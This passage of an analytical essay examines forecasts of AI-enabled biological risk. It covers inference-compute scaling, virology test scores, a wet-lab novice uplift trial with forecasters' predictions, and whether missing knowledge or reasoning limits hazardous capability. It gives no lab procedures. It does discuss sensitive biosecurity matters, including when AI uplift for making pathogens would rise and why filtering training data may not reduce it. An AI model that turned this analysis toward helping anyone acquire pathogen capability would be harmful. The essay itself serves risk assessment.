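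For that to happen, each tenfold increase in inference compute would have to improve performance as much as using about 5.6 times as much training compute. Ord cites earlier research that puts this figure between 3 and 10, but the same research found that gains often level off after a few factors of ten. Ord accepts this limit and doesn't think regulators should abandon compute thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still be those with the most training. But he expects developers to keep raising the point at which gains level off, and notes that o3 could use 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini.

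Gains from longer thinking level off, which limits recall more than reasoning. Closed-book accuracy on trivia mostly stopped rising after the first few hundred tokens of thinking, so a very large token budget would mainly raise r in the ten-step model. A budget that includes searches can also raise k. A hazard evaluation should therefore report how many tokens a model used, how many searches it could make and which sources it could reach.

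Ord suggests that regulators could rely more on tests of specific abilities if evaluators assume large inference budgets. He notes that the EU AI Act's code of practice already requires developers to account for inference compute. Testing at maximum effort, as OpenAI does, partly accounts for large budgets, but a user can still use more compute than that by sampling many answers or running the model for longer with outside software.

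Scores at several token budgets would be more useful to a forecaster than a single maximum score. If scores have stopped rising by 10,000 tokens, a larger budget probably won't change the risk much. If they are still rising at the highest budget tested, users may be able to get better performance from the same model later, as computing becomes cheaper, without any change to its weights.

### How past forecasts turned out

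In two surveys about biological risk, one group of forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would improve, and the other overestimated how much it would help.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the VCT's troubleshooting questions by early 2026.

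Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030. But o3 had matched the team by April 2025, according to a test the Forecasting Research Institute ran with SecureBio. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached another survey milestone, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

The second survey asked people to predict the results of the laboratory trial in which novices worked for eight weeks with or without AI. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the answers of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These are their median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

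| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

A success rate of 27% would have meant about 21 successes in the AI group, but there were four. Four successes in a group that size are consistent with a true rate of roughly 1% to 13%, so the median forecast was clearly too high.

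Forecasters were certainly wrong about how many novices would succeed, but it's less clear that they overestimated the relative benefit of AI. Their two medians imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely, and the trial's confidence interval for that ratio runs up to about 2.6.

Superforecasters came closest, though the three groups were too small to show a real difference between them. Virologists may have underestimated how hard their own routine work is for a beginner. Besides facts and inferences, the tasks required manual skill, which a model can't provide through text.

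Together, the two surveys suggest that test scores and practical results need separate forecasts. The trial shows why it would be a mistake to move every forecast about AI and biology forward by five years based on the VCT result alone.

The surveys also suggest that experts may not act on their own conditional forecasts. Participants in the first survey put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. AI had done so by the second survey, yet the median forecast was still 0.3%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the participants were different and the second survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But the broader definition should have raised the second estimate, if anything. Either the second group gave the VCT much less weight, or it expected safeguards to offset the danger.

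Experts in the first survey expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Even with that AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if developers kept their models' weights private and prevented users from bypassing safeguards, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

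After learning the results of the trial, 26 of the 65 people who took a follow-up survey lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Respondents expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, and 11% in 2030.

These forecasts are cautious. If the laboratory tasks consisted of ten independent, equally hard steps, a success rate of 5.2% would mean that people got each step right about 74% of the time. If they got each step right 80% of the time, about 11% of them would finish, and at 90% per step, over a third would. The real tasks weren't ten equal steps, but a modest improvement in each part of a long task can still greatly increase how many people complete it.

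Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a larger benefit would change the risk of an epidemic. The median estimate rose to 0.7% when they assumed that 25% of the AI group would succeed in a new trial, compared with 5% of the others. Forecasters thought a fivefold benefit in the laboratory would only roughly double the risk, because an attacker has to overcome other obstacles too.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* derives a steeper relationship from historical cases and expert judgement. It estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI increased the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. That estimate also assumes significant results in a study of how attackers would operate. It is highly uncertain and starts from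 what people can do in practice. A forecaster with only a test score must first estimate how far that score translates into practical success, and the trial shows that experts can easily get this wrong.

### Does missing knowledge still set the pace?

One argument for expecting hazards to grow without new domain knowledge is that many of the relevant facts are already public, but few people can find them, connect them and work out why an experiment failed. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that the long training needed to work with pathogens has limited how many people can do it, and that models now threaten to remove this barrier.

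The ten-step model supports part of this argument. When facts are fairly easy to get, small improvements in reasoning add up over many steps, and a search tool makes those improvements more valuable. Filtering a model's training text might then do little to reduce the danger, because a user could supply the missing documents. Consistent with this, OpenAI's gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini in biology despite having less biology in its training text.

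The opposing view is that the missing facts are often ones nobody has written down clearly. An experienced virologist may know how healthy cells look or which step of a protocol usually fails. A search tool can't raise k for such facts, and neither can extra thinking if nothing in the model's training text bears on them. On this view, reasoning training should raise test scores faster than it raises success in the laboratory. The trial's results fit that prediction, but they would also fit if novices had failed to use good advice.

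Progress may differ from one hazard to another. Designing a computer program that analyses genetic sequences depends mostly on published facts and checkable steps, so better reasoning could quickly improve AI performance on it. Growing cells depends much more on experience. A forecaster who expects one rate of progress for all of biology will probably underestimate progress in designing the program and overestimate progress in growing cells.

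A fairly simple experiment could show whether missing facts or weak reasoning limits a model's performance on a particular task. Evaluators would give one model the same harmless laboratory problems at low and high reasoning effort, each with and without the relevant reference material. If missing facts are the limit, high effort should help little without the material and much more with it. If reasoning is the limit, high effort should help substantially even without the material.

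In the ten-step model, extra effort raises the success rate from 12% to 28% without documents and from 32% to 74% with them. Both are increases of about 2.3 times, but the gain is 16 percentage points without documents and 42 with them. An evaluator who ran only the closed-book version would see the smaller gain and could seriously underestimate what the same AI can do for someone with a good library.
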